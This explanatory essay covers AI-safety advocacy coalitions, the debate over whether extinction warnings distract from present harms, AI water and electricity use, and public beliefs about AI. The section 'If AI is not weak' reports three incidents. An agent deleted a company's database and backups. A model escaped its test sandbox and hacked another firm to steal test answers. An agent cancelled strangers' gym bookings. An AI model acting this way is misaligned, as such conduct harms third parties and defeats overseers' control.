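Nobody seems to defend the second approach outright in print. The closest is *Why not take the AI fight to the ground*, a June 2026 LessWrong post. It notes that many people believe data centers are about to take all their energy and water, and suggests that those who fear advanced AI ally with these people instead of "extolling the virtues of data centers". The writer doesn't think a moratorium is good policy, but would tolerate parts of one in exchange for influence over it. For example, a county commissioner could slip a clause against "untested models" into a local ban, mainly to get people thinking about what an untested model is. A similar clause could go into a state ballot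 measure, and the writer doesn't mind if most voters fail to notice it.

This proposal leaves false beliefs alone and doesn't recommend spreading them. It would still damage trust if voters found out.

Masley says that nobody senior in AI safety or effective altruism has ever asked him to stop correcting the statistics. He accuses other groups of using bad numbers to fire up their supporters, but doesn't name them. The Algorithmic Bridge says of attempts to correct opponents about water that "it doesn't matter", but it is explaining why corrections fail, not advising people to repeat the error.

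Honest campaigns can mislead too. Taylor and Levin include "unsustainable energy and water consumption" in their list of shared concerns without saying how much AI uses. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend vivid stories such as that of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after conversations with a chatbot, partly because people judge how common something is by how easily an example comes to mind. They acknowledge that this can make such deaths seem more common than they are. Even a true story can therefore mislead unless the campaign also says how rare the harm is.

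### Leaving with a narrow remedy

The main objection to this approach is that people who join a coalition over a narrow harm may accept a narrow remedy and leave. A resident worried about a well might be satisfied if the data center installs a cooling system that recycles water. New York's governor has paused state environmental permits for large data centers for up to a year. According to Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*, the order directs the state's environmental agency to look for ways to address concerns about how data centers operate there. The agency could fully carry out that order without examining what AI models can do.

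Trippenbach and colleagues see the same danger in their own plan, because parental controls or age limits on chatbots could "pacify public concern" and leave regulators no better able to deal with more serious harms. Sterri and Skjelbred, in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, compare this to a problem that socialists, civil rights activists and opponents of animal farming have faced. Small reforms help now but may weaken a movement's motivation. That loss would matter a great deal for a ban on risky AI research, which needs public support for as long as it lasts.

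Residents may not be so easily satisfied. Masley doubts the poll in which people said water recycling made them more supportive of data centers, because other arguments produced similar shifts, even the odd claim that AI can fight inflation. He suspects respondents gave the answer they thought they should. But a resident who rejects every offer may still want only to keep the data center out.

Supporters reply that campaigners can choose a remedy that addresses several worries at once. The group Evitable wants to end the race to superintelligence. Its founder's essay, *AI is not inevitable*, says people can support that mission without believing that superintelligence is real. A pause on construction could please a farmer who wants to protect an aquifer, a worker who fears for a job and a researcher who wants more time for safety work.

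This reply works best when the harm comes from the model itself. A law that makes companies test chatbots for danger to children gives a regulator access to the models, and the regulator can then test for other dangers. Water use and noise come from the building, so an engineer can fix them without changing the model. A construction ban affects the models too, but only while it lasts, so the conditions for lifting it matter a great deal. Taylor and Levin write that the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez ban would end once laws "actually constrain datacenter harms". The announcement from Sanders' office, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), sets a much broader condition, which includes safeguards against products that threaten "the future of humanity". If even the ban's advocates can describe it in the narrower way, Congress might well settle for the narrower condition.

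## The case that extinction warnings are the distraction

Some critics of the AI companies would probably not mind if Congress dropped "the future of humanity" from the bill. They think fear of a future superintelligence is the most harmful misperception, because it draws attention away from what AI already does to people and from the power of the companies that sell it. Experts are so divided that this fear is hard to call a misperception. But there is some evidence about the critics' other claims, which concern how extinction warnings affect investment, regulation and public attention.

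### How the argument developed

Crawford and Calo (2016) made an early version of the argument in *Nature*, complaining that fears about AI's future were distracting researchers from systems already at work in hospitals and courts. One example was software that judges used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag Black defendants as white ones. Another was a program that predicted which pneumonia patients would develop complications. The hospital automatically sent asthma patients to intensive care, so they rarely appeared in its records as needing further care, and the program learned to recommend sending them home. Crawford and Calo did not call thought experiments about superintelligence worthless, but they wanted researchers to study the social effects of real systems as well.

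The dispute became angrier in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a well-known paper on the risks of language models. Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, who co-wrote the paper, criticized the letter. According to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell said that ignoring present harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have". She also thought the letter's account of AI benefited the institute's supporters, who included Elon Musk's foundation.

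Two months later, the Center for AI Safety released its statement on extinction. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) replied that a "rogue human" with AI's help was likely to cause a disaster long before a rogue machine could. They argued that if the signatories really believed current systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the signatories should have been calling to eliminate those systems. Since most signatories probably didn't believe this, Lazar and colleagues concluded, harms that people could reduce now deserved priority. They accepted that extreme future risks belonged in the discussion, as long as those risks didn't dominate it.

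A harsher *Nature* editorial that summer argued that the image of an all-powerful machine makes countries race to develop AI. The race, it said, attracts investment and weakens the case for regulating the industry. The AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, reproduced this passage on its website. The editorial also complained that a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominated the conversation.

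In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender gave a longer list of present harms, including wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and management software that cheats workers out of wages. They also claimed that language models have no understanding of what they write, "let alone the ability to reason". In their view, corporate laboratories produce "junk science" that makes the models look intelligent, and people who fear extinction then cite it.

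### Schneier's version

The security technologist Bruce Schneier signed the 2023 extinction statement and regretted it within days. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, Schneier (2023) explained that he didn't think AI could cause human extinction. He had read the statement as grouping AI with pandemics and nuclear war, as a risk worth taking seriously without panic.

In a July 2026 essay on data centers, Schneier and Sanders ask political organizers to leave the issue of superintelligence alone. They call the concentration of wealth and power in AI companies "the greatest existential risk facing society today". They describe a congressional primary in New York in which political committees linked to Anthropic and to OpenAI spent millions of dollars on opposite sides of the debate over "AI safety". They argue that both companies profit from the idea that their products are so powerful that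 controlling them is the world's most important challenge. They want organizers to campaign against corporate power instead, with demands such as a tax on AI computation, public financing of elections and AI models developed under public control.

In March, Sanders and Schneier (2026) argued in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* that resentment of a government that serves technology companies might win votes. It could divide President Trump's supporters, many of whom already oppose local data centers, whereas complaints about AI's affront to human dignity have "limited political salience". The essay's main example of the government serving these companies is Trump's December 2025 executive order, which told the administration to sue states that regulate AI and to withhold money from them. Sanders and Schneier cite polls in which large majorities favored regulation, but none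 that compares a message about government favoring technology companies with one about catastrophe.

Schneier and Sanders (2026) give the theory behind the advice in an August essay, *Separating AI’s Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems*. They imagine an AI assistant for a doctor. It could give the doctor more time with each patient, or managers could give the doctor five times as many patients and fire four colleagues. The software is the same in both cases, and which outcome occurs depends on market incentives. Schneier and Sanders therefore think that research pauses, data center moratoria and government screening of advanced models miss the larger problem. They would rather raise taxes on profits, enforce antitrust law strictly and make companies pay their own energy and environmental costs.

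A reader who commented on the August essay objected that some abilities are dangerous whoever profits from them. Schneier and Sanders cite China's success with models that anyone can download as evidence that restricting AI is futile. But if such a model makes hacking easier, it does so for everyone, and antitrust law can't change that. Restrictions may therefore be both hard to enforce and badly needed.

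Some impatience with apocalyptic talk also comes from the labor movement, though there the talk can be about jobs. Fong (2026), in *Let's Not Confuse Labor's Problems with White-Collar AI Doomerism*, answers a fellow writer who fears that AI will leave unions with too few workers to matter. Fong calculates that if AI eliminated 30% of America's professional jobs, unions would lose 1.65 million members and their share of the workforce would fall from 10% to 8.9%. He considers that bad, but not the end of organized labor, whose crisis he thinks has other causes. His reassurance depends on the assumption that AI would leave every other kind of job untouched.

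### Testing the premises

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstructed the distraction argument from articles and interviews. Slightly simplified, it runs:

1. Extinction warnings increase hype about AI and investment in it.
2. They give technology executives more influence over regulation.
3. They lead companies and politicians to concentrate on future systems.
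4. These effects take attention away from the harms that AI causes today.

An employee of the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, co-wrote the paper. It is therefore not a neutral source, but its reasoning is easy enough to check.

Funding for generative AI, which produces text and images, grew nearly eightfold from its 2022 level to reach $25.2 billion. Swoboda and colleagues think ChatGPT's success explains this growth better than extinction warnings do, and that it also explains why more people began to worry about extinction. They found no evidence that the warnings brought in money. Some investors may still have taken a founder's warning as a sign of a powerful product, but critics who say this happened on a large scale need to provide evidence.

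The claim about regulation has more support. The Conversation reported in 2023 that Sam Altman had suggested the government license companies to train AI, which could have kept smaller competitors out. The head of Stability AI, a rival company, called licenses "a kinda moat". Lazar and colleagues thought that rules against rogue AI would entrench the industry's leaders. Swoboda and colleagues reply that executives have long dominated policy debates in other industries, and that tobacco and energy companies did so by playing down the risks.

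The critics also disagree about what AI companies gain from the warnings. *Nature* said that doomsday talk weakens the case for regulation, while The Conversation warned that it would produce regulation that suits the biggest firms. Both could happen if companies used the warnings to replace strict rules with convenient ones. But the New York primary is hard to reconcile with the idea that alarm about catastrophe reliably helps AI companies. If it did, OpenAI's allies would have little reason to spend millions opposing candidates who want stricter safety laws. The companies seem to be fighting over regulation that would help some of them and burden others.

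Swoboda and colleagues cite evidence that extinction warnings have not drawn attention away from AI's other harms. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content in 2024 and vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses. Companies also kept reacting to ordinary embarrassments, as when Google took an image generator offline for producing biased and historically inaccurate pictures. Interest in AI ethics, measured by internet searches and by funding for organizations that work on it, held steady or grew.

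All this makes a large distraction effect unlikely, at least up to 2024, but doesn't rule out a smaller one, because nobody knows what legislators would have done without the warnings. The critics' best example is probably Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit, which emphasized existential risk and had a limited number of sessions. Swoboda and colleagues compare it to climate summits, which put global warming ahead of habitat loss. That is a reasonable defense of the choice of topic, but it implies that the organizers did have to prioritize some harms over others.

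### How small a risk can people ignore?

The philosopher Huw Price had a different complaint about the *Nature* editorial. In *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024), he argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Emergency rooms follow this rule when they examine many people with chest pain who turn out to be fine, because missing one heart attack is much worse than wasting a test.

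Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that cold weather could make the seals in its booster rockets fail, but managers overruled them. NASA's management said it aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while NASA engineers who answered a survey by the physicist Richard Feynman put the risk at about 1 in 100. AI that threatened the whole species would need to carry a far lower risk than either figure. Price suggests the rate for commercial aviation, roughly one serious accident per ten million flights, as a very crude upper limit on that risk.

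Even a one-in-ten-million chance of killing all eight billion people is a lot of risk, because it amounts to 800 expected deaths. The median machine learning researcher in the survey Hoes and Gilardi cite put the chance at 5%, which is 500,000 times as high.

One objection, which philosophers call Pascal's mugging, is that anyone could then block anything by describing a big enough disaster. Price answers that the objection applies to tiny probabilities, and experts' estimates for AI are far from tiny. Hanna and Bender would reject those estimates because they consider the scenarios imaginary. But they would have to be almost certain of that to dismiss the danger entirely, and it is hard to see how anyone could be when leading scientists disagree.

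This is a strong reply to *Nature*, which dismissed the warnings as "fearmongering". It has less force against Lazar and colleagues, who agree that extreme risks deserve some attention and dispute only how much. Price's principle doesn't settle how much time a legislature should spend on a danger, because that also depends on whether the legislature can do anything useful yet. Price recommends working on present and future risks together.

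Lazar and colleagues would start with people who misuse AI, but Swoboda and colleagues argue that working out which kinds of misuse matter most may require studying the worst disasters that misuse could lead to.

### A critic changes his mind

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who co-wrote the 2023 reply to the extinction statement, has since abandoned the distraction argument. In 2025, Hoes and Gilardi published experiments that found that headlines about existential risk did not reduce concern about immediate harms. Narayanan then wrote publicly that he had been "wrong about the distraction argument", and added that he had changed his mind more than a year earlier.

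Narayanan distinguished between individual opinions, which the experiments measured, and the advocacy coalitions that influence policy, and he thought the fear had proved unfounded for both. He said that since Biden's 2023 executive order, people worried about AI safety and people worried about AI ethics had often benefited from each other's efforts, though they were generally unwilling to work together. His point about coalitions is an informed observer's judgment, not backed by a count of laws or campaigns. Still, he had argued the opposite in public and had no obvious reason to favor the other side.

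According to the Berkman Klein Center (2025), a Harvard research center, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor challenge the idea that AI is an existential threat and compare it to electricity, a "normal" technology with very large effects. A person can think extinction warnings are mistaken without thinking that they distract anyone.

### If AI is not weak

Recent events have weakened Hanna and Bender's claim that language models can't reason. They compared the models to enormous Magic 8 Balls, toys that give random answers to questions, but no such toy could do what AI systems did in three incidents from 2026 that Schneier describes in *Latest Essays*, a collection of his recent articles. In April an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, ran into a problem during routine work and deleted a company's database and all its backups. In July OpenAI gave an unreleased model a hacking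 test, and the model escaped its isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into another company's systems to steal the answers. Another agent got someone into a full gym class by working out how to cancel other people's reservations.

People can still argue about whether such systems understand anything, but a model can break into a company without understanding it, in whatever sense Hanna and Bender mean. These incidents don't show that AI could kill everyone, but they do disprove one reason for dismissing the possibility, which is that models can only produce plausible text.

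Most of the position holds without that claim. Biased court software harms defendants and deepfakes harm their victims no matter how capable the best models become. The argument about corporate power gets stronger as AI improves, because a company whose product can replace lawyers and programmers stands to collect much of what they now earn. Schneier's case has never depended on AI being weak. In a November 2026 article, he argues that the biggest threat may come from machines that do exactly what people ask by finding loopholes in everything from software to tax law.

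But his own examples make it harder to argue that organizers should avoid the subject of superintelligence. In July he and Sanders called both companies' positions on safety "more marketing than principled concern". By September he was writing about a model that had escaped its test and attacked a stranger's computers, a small version of what people who warn about superintelligence fear. Taxing OpenAI's profits would not have kept that model contained, and a public laboratory that built the same model would have faced the same problem.

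## How much water and electricity AI uses, and what people believe it uses

The choice between correcting the public's beliefs about AI's resource use and building on them depends partly on how wrong those beliefs are. The most famous claim, that a chatbot uses a bottle of water for every prompt, overstates the amount by a factor of 30 or more. Worries about water in dry places, electricity bills and local air pollution are much better founded.

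### Counting the water

"Water use" can mean withdrawal or consumption. Withdrawal is all the water that a facility takes from a river, an aquifer or a utility. Consumption is the part that it doesn't return, usually because the water evaporates. Many data centers get rid of heat with cooling towers, which evaporate roughly 80% of the water they take in, according to *Making AI Less "Thirsty"* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023). Power plants in the United States consume a much smaller share. On average, they withdraw about 44 liters for each kilowatt-hour they generate and consume about 3.

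Anyone who confuses water withdrawal with water consumption can be wrong by a factor of ten. Li and colleagues projected that AI worldwide would withdraw 4.2 to 6.6 billion cubic meters of water in 2027 and consume 0.38 to 0.60 billion. *Beyond the Last Truffula Tree* (2026), an academic paper on making AI more sustainable, gives the withdrawal range as AI's "water footprint", which Li and colleagues use to mean consumption unless they specify otherwise.

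A data center consumes water on site, for cooling, and off site, at the power plants that supply its electricity. Making the chips takes water too, but Li and colleagues left it out of their estimates per request because companies publish so little about it. Their formula is:

water per request = server energy × (on-site liters per kWh + overhead × power-plant liters per kWh)

The overhead is the building's total electricity use divided by the electricity that reaches its computers. An overhead of 1.17 means cooling and other equipment add 17% to the electricity the computers use.

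Li and colleagues applied this method to GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, using figures that Microsoft had published for its data centers. A medium-length request took about 4 watt-hours, or 0.004 kWh. At the American average of 0.55 liters per kWh, cooling consumed 0.004 × 0.55 liters, or 2.2 milliliters (mL). Power plants consumed 0.004 × 1.17 × 3.142 liters, or 14.7 mL. The total was 16.9 mL per request, so about 30 requests consumed a 500 mL bottle of water.

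Water use per request varies by location. A bottle covered about 70 requests in Ireland but only about 10 in Washington state, which gets most of its electricity from dams. The calculation includes water that evaporates from the reservoirs behind the dams. In *I might have found the specific way*, Masley objects that those reservoirs would lose the same water with or without data centers. Excluding this evaporation cuts Washington's figure from 47.5 mL per request to about 5.5 mL.

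### How thirty requests became one

The estimate started to change in retelling soon after it appeared. In May 2023 the polling company Verasight asked 1,000 Americans whether they knew that "about 16 oz of water", roughly a bottle, was required to power an average ChatGPT conversation. *Most Americans don't realize ChatGPT conversations use water* (2023) reports that 10% said yes. The question presented the figure as a fact and applied it to a "conversation", which could be a single question and answer, although the original estimate was for dozens of responses.

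Estimates rose much more in September 2024, when the Washington Post worked with Shaolei Ren, the engineering professor who had led the research on GPT-3. The newspaper reported that GPT-4, a newer model, used 519 mL of water to write a 100-word email. The calculation assumed that the email took 140 Wh of electricity, 35 times the GPT-3 figure. Water use per unit of energy had hardly changed, so the higher energy figure explains almost all of the increase.

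The 140 Wh figure was implausible. Masley points out that the servers running GPT-4 drew about 10 kilowatts, so a request using 140 Wh would have occupied a whole server for 50 seconds, but each server handles many requests at once and answers them within seconds. He thinks Ren took measurements of a much smaller model and scaled them up to GPT-4's rumored size, although GPT-4 reportedly used only a fraction of its network at a time.

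Ren gives a different explanation. In Sentient's *Everyone's Talking About ChatGPT's Water Use*, he says that the energy figure came from the mid-2024 version of EcoLogits, a public calculator. He is in a good position to know, since the estimate is his. But he and Masley agree that it is out of date, and Ren says that it "should not be used to describe general AI/ChatGPT or today's optimized systems". EcoLogits now puts an email written by ChatGPT at about 6 mL. Submer, a company that sells cooling systems for data centers, reports that Ren's revised figure is about 15 mL per prompt, including 5 mL for on-site cooling.

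The Post's estimate was for one model writing one email in an average American data center, and power plants used most of the water. Other publications soon dropped these details. Fortune told readers that ChatGPT consumes "just over one bottle" to write an email, and an engineering magazine turned this into a bottle for every 100-word request. Masley found the claim in an explainer by the fact-checking site Snopes in January 2025 and in Newsweek as late as February 2026. He says people who see the Post's graphic often assume that the data center itself uses the whole bottle.

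People who repeated the figure in 2024 were relying on an expert's published estimate, though other researchers had already estimated far lower energy use. Even the expert has since abandoned the figure, so anyone who confidently repeats it now holds a misperception.

### A thousand times too high

Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* overstated the water needs of a planned Chilean data center about a thousandfold because of a unit error. A cubic meter holds 1,000 liters, so confusing the two units produces an error of this size.

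Correcting the error in the bottle claim reduces the amount to a few teaspoons of water, which is too little to make headlines. Even after correction, Hao's claim describes a single building that needs more water than a town.

Journalists still make such mistakes. Fast Company Middle East reported that a prompt to an AI agent used around 150 kilowatt-hours, but the researcher it was quoting had written 150 watt-hours. The larger figure would power an average American home for about five days. Errors can also understate AI's resource use. PC Gamer divided ChatGPT's reported daily water use by the country's and got a percentage ten times too low.

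### Newer figures, and what they leave out

AI companies published almost nothing about the water and electricity used by individual prompts until 2025. That June, Sam Altman wrote that an average ChatGPT prompt used 0.34 Wh of electricity and 0.3 mL of water, but he did not explain how OpenAI had calculated this. In August, *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang et al., 2025) reported 0.24 Wh and 0.26 mL, about five drops, for the median text prompt to Google's Gemini assistant. Its electricity figure comes from measurements of Google's servers as they answered real users, and includes idle machines and data center overhead.

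However, Google's water figure covers only cooling. Adding the water that power plants use, based on the American average that Li and colleagues used, brings it to about 1 mL. The French company Mistral reported 45 mL for a 400-token response (roughly 300 words) in a life-cycle assessment, which is meant to count a product's effects from manufacture onwards.

| Estimate | Water | What it counts |
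|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 request (Li and colleagues) | 17 mL | Cooling and power plants |
| GPT-4 email (Ren for the Washington Post, 2024) | 519 mL | Cooling and power plants |
| Average ChatGPT prompt (Altman, 2025) | 0.3 mL | Not stated |
| Median Gemini prompt (Elsworth and colleagues) | 0.26 mL | Cooling only |
| Mistral response (2025) | 45 mL | Life cycle |
| Chatbot prompt (Ren's revised figure) | 15 mL | Cooling and power plants |

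Outsiders' estimates of the energy are similar to those from Google and OpenAI, which have an interest in reporting low numbers. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026) collected 134 published estimates for different AI tasks and adjusted them to count the same equipment. Five independent estimates for a typical chatbot answer fell between 0.24 and 0.42 Wh.

People now commonly use AI for more than chat. An agent may call a model dozens of times to carry out one instruction, processing its notes again at each step. Bahi estimates that a short chat answer uses 0.34 Wh, an answer with extended reasoning uses 4.7 Wh, and one coding-agent task uses 150 Wh.

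The agent figure comes from The Climate Brink's *The real energy use of agentic AI*, in which the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather analyzed eight weeks of his own logs. His 1,138 prompts set off more than 14,000 calls to the model and used about 170 kWh. Only 0.4% of the text the model processed was output he could read. The estimate could be off by a factor of two in either direction because AI companies don't disclose how much energy models use to reread text. Hausfather is also a much heavier user than most people.

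At the average rates Li and colleagues used, 150 Wh takes a little over half a liter of water, mostly at power plants. So the bottle claim is about right for a long agent task, though badly wrong for a chatbot prompt. Masley's corrections and Google's five-drop estimate are accurate for chat, but a programmer who runs agents all day uses much more water than those figures imply.

### A year of chatting

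Suppose two people in a household each send a chatbot 20 prompts a day, or 14,600 a year between them. The average American uses 82 gallons of water a day at home, according to the Environmental Protection Agency, so the household uses about 60,000 gallons, or 227,000 liters, a year.

| Water per prompt | Couple's prompts for a year | Compared with their water use at home |
|---|---|---|
| 0.26 mL (Google, cooling only) | 4 liters | 0.002% |
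| 15 mL (Ren's revised figure) | 219 liters | 0.1% |
| 519 mL (the bottle claim) | 7,577 liters | 3.3% |

Ren's figure is the fairest of the three for this comparison, which still overstates the chatbot's share of the couple's water use because most of his 15 mL is used at power plants, while the 82 gallons leave out the water behind their other electricity and their food. Even so, giving up chatbots would save the couple less water in a year than one of them uses at home in a day. The year's savings would equal about four loads of laundry, based on a figure from the Bennett School of Public Policy (2025) at Cambridge, or the water needed to produce half a pound of beef, based on Sentient's figure. Masley told the Carnegie Endowment (2026) that he knew of no major researcher who thinks an individual's chatbot use adds up to something worth worrying about.

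Even if the bottle claim were true, chatbots would add only about 3% to the couple's water use. A family that avoids chatbots to save water overestimates the saving, and it may also not know how much water it uses for everything else. The Bennett School thinks people drastically underestimate that use, which would help explain why half a liter sounds like so much.

A year of heavy agent use at Hausfather's rate, however, would take about 1,100 kWh of electricity, a tenth of what an average American household uses. It would also take around 4,000 liters of water, 3.5% of what one person uses at home.

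### One building in a dry district

The water for all those small prompts comes from particular places. Suppose a company builds a data center in a desert district of 25,000 people, and its servers draw 100 megawatts around the clock.

1. The servers use 100,000 kW × 24 hours, or 2.4 million kWh a day.
2. Microsoft's data centers in Arizona consume an average of 1.63 liters of water on site per kWh, so the new one evaporates about 3.9 million liters a day, or 1.03 million gallons.
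3. At 82 gallons each, the residents use 2.05 million gallons a day at home.

The data center therefore accounts for a third of the combined total. The district would have to supply more than that, because a cooling tower also drains some of the water it takes in, and demand would peak on the hottest days, when water is likely to be scarcest. Yet 3.9 million liters is enough to cool the servers for 15 billion median Gemini prompts. A company's claim that a prompt uses five drops of water and its neighbors' complaints about their wells can both be true.

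Google's data center with the highest water use in 2024, in Iowa, used around a billion gallons, well over twice as much as the invented one in the example. But one of its Texas sites used only about 10,000 gallons that year because it relies on a different kind of cooling. Evaporative cooling is still widespread, according to Submer. It is therefore a mistake to assume either that every data center drains the local supply or that none do.

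*Beyond the Last Truffula Tree* reports that no federal rule makes companies disclose their water use, and that fewer than a third of operators measure how efficiently they use water. It also shows that national averages can mislead, because the American West and Southwest have about 20% of the country's servers but around 70% of the industry's "water scarcity footprint", a measure that gives more weight to water from dry places.

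### National totals

American data centers consumed about 17 billion gallons of water for cooling in 2023, the latest year with national figures, and another 211 billion through the generation of their electricity, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. The cooling water is less than 1% of the public water supply, and golf courses use about 30 times as much. Worldwide, farming accounts for about 70% of freshwater withdrawals. The laboratory expects data centers' cooling water use to grow two- to fourfold by 2028.

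Electricity is a bigger issue. The laboratory's newest estimates are that data centers used 192 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 4.7% of the country's electricity (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026, *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*). The central forecast for 2030 is 11.8%, with a range of 9.5% to 15.3%. At least seven states could pass 20% by then, according to E&E News' *Data centers' share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030*.

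These totals cover all data centers, including those that store photographs and stream films. Bahi cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that servers built for AI will account for 31% of data centers' electricity worldwide in 2026. Chat uses very little of this electricity, since a billion short answers a day need only about 14 megawatts of continuous power. But if a billion people each gave agents ten tasks a day, the agents would need about 63 gigawatts, close to what all the world's data centers draw in 2026.

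### Bills and air

A new data center can raise or lower a household's electricity bill. Utilities charge customers for power plants and transmission lines, and a large new customer can share the cost of the existing ones or make the utility build more. Suppose a utility spreads $500 million of fixed costs over 5 billion kWh, or 10 cents per kWh, and a data center adds another billion kWh. If connecting it costs $50 million, the charge falls to 9.2 cents, and a household that uses 900 kWh a month saves $7.50 a month. If connecting it costs $200 million, the charge rises to 11.7 cents, and the same household pays $15 more a month.

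It is reasonable to fear the second outcome. Smith and colleagues expect data centers to cause a third of the growth in American electricity demand between 2024 and 2030, so utilities have to build for them. *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental impact of AI*, an Associated Press story (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026), cites a utilities expert at Michigan State University who said that a single data center can need as much infrastructure as an entire city. Many families would also struggle to pay higher bills. *Perceptions of AI and data centers* (Buttorff, Danilola and colleagues, 2026) found that nearly 47% of Houston-area residents had trouble paying an energy bill at least once in the past year.

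None of this shows how much data centers have already added to a typical bill. That amount depends on local prices and on whether regulators make the companies pay for what they need. It is reasonable to fear a higher bill, but the evidence doesn't show that a data center must cause one.

Concern about air pollution is also well founded near some sites. A study cited by E&E News found that a third of planned data centers are meant to generate their own power, mostly from natural gas. Gas turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog. People living next to the turbines breathe more of these gases than they would if the power came from a distant station. Masley himself counts the pollution from Musk's data center in Memphis as a real harm.

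Dry coolers use no water on site, but they usually need more electricity. A county that requires them to protect its aquifer may therefore get more pollution from nearby turbines.

### What people believe

AP-NORC's *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental consequences of AI* (2026), a poll of 3,424 adults conducted in July, found that 53% were extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental impact, up from 41% in 2025. Among adults under 30, the figure rose from 38% to 60%. The share who thought AI would do more to hurt the environment than help it rose from 33% to 47%.

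People worry more about AI than about older industries. Ramakrishnan and Sanders report that only about three in ten were as concerned about meat production or air travel. McDermott and Sanders reported the same order a year earlier, with AI also ahead of cryptocurrency. In 2026, about two-thirds of Democrats and four in ten Republicans were highly concerned about AI.

This ranking doesn't prove that anyone has a fact wrong, though it looks odd next to the figures for beef. Some people don't think AI is worth the water, and someone who has read the Berkeley forecasts or lives near a gas turbine might well say "very concerned" too.

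To find out whether people hold false beliefs, pollsters would have to ask them for numbers, and preferably ask how sure they are. No published survey appears to have asked a representative sample of Americans to estimate how much water AI uses. Omni Calculator's *Who Should Pay for AI's Water Bill?* (2026), a commercial survey of 703 Americans, asked about awareness and responsibility. Verasight gave respondents the number, so the 10% who said they were aware may simply have been agreeing with the question.

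*From Perception to Action* (2026), the closest study to a test of people's estimates, asked 77 people how much energy a ChatGPT query uses compared with a Google search. About 48% said five times as much and about 32% said ten times. The study counted 68 of the 77 as wrong, which matches the number who answered two, five or ten times. But Google published the usual figure for a search, 0.3 Wh, in 2009. If searches have become much more efficient since then, some of those answers could be right. The sample is also far too small to show what the public thinks.

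Buttorff and colleagues came closer to measuring what people believe about water use. In April 2026 they asked 1,525 Houston-area residents who was most responsible for the state's water problems, and allowed more than one answer. State regulators came first with 57.6%, while AI and data centers got 31.5% and agriculture got 25.7%. Respondents were assigning blame, and many blamed regulators, who use hardly any water. So the results don't necessarily show that people think data centers use more water than agriculture, which would almost certainly be wrong. Some may have blamed data centers for adding to a shortage that farms had been part of for generations.

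## What people believe about AI's abilities and its most severe risks

It is harder to tell whether someone is wrong to dismiss the chance of an AI catastrophe than whether they have overstated a data center's water use, because water use can be measured and the chance of a catastrophe can't. Beliefs about how AI works and what it can already do are easier to check, and many Americans hold false ones. These beliefs probably affect how people judge the risk of catastrophe, since anyone who thinks a chatbot merely retrieves stored text has little reason to fear it.

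### How people think chatbots work

In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and Tavern Research asked 2,301 American adults what a chatbot is doing when it responds to a question. *How do people think AI works?* (2026), an analysis of the data by the academic Punya Mishra, reports that 45% thought it was looking up the exact answer in a database. 21% thought it was following a script of prewritten responses, and 6% thought a person in the background was writing each answer. Only 28% chose the accurate description, that it guesses which words should come next based on patterns it has learned. Regular users did no better, at 27%.

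Some of these people may have been thinking of chatbots that search the web before they answer, as many now do. Others were probably guessing, since 42% of the sample had never used a chatbot. CNTI's *Where Information Comes From*, based on interviews in the United States and India, found that people have no clear vocabulary for how chatbots produce language, so they use human words such as "thinking" and "reading". Someone who describes chatbots that way could easily choose the database answer in a poll.

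Mishra worries that people who think chatbots look up their answers in a database will trust them too much. The same belief could also make people underrate AI, because a system that only looks things up could not write a new program or find an unknown security flaw. Learning how chatbots work doesn't necessarily correct this underestimate. Hanna and Bender know that language models predict words, and they concluded that the models can't reason. But knowing that a model produces text by predicting words is little help in judging how hard a problem it can solve.

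About half of Americans have little recent experience with AI on which to base their beliefs. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT leads as 49% of Americans adopt AI, changing search habits* (2026) cites a Pew Research Center survey in which 49% of adults used chatbots, up from 33% in 2024. When Ipsos (2026) asked 2,021 people which AI services they had used in the past week, 49% said none. *AI Data Centers Are Not Popular, But Does It Matter?* (Clark and Halsey, 2026) reports that more than half of the registered voters surveyed in December 2025 rarely used AI or had never heard of it.

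### How fast people think AI is improving

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly puts the same questions to AI experts, the public and superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting events. In spring 2026 it asked when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median answer was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

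The gap arises because the public expects slower progress after 2026. The public's estimate of how long a task AI would manage at that success rate by the end of 2026 was 3 hours, close to the experts' 3.4. Going from 3 hours to 8 takes about 1.4 doublings, so the public's two answers imply that the length of task AI can manage will double every seven or eight years.

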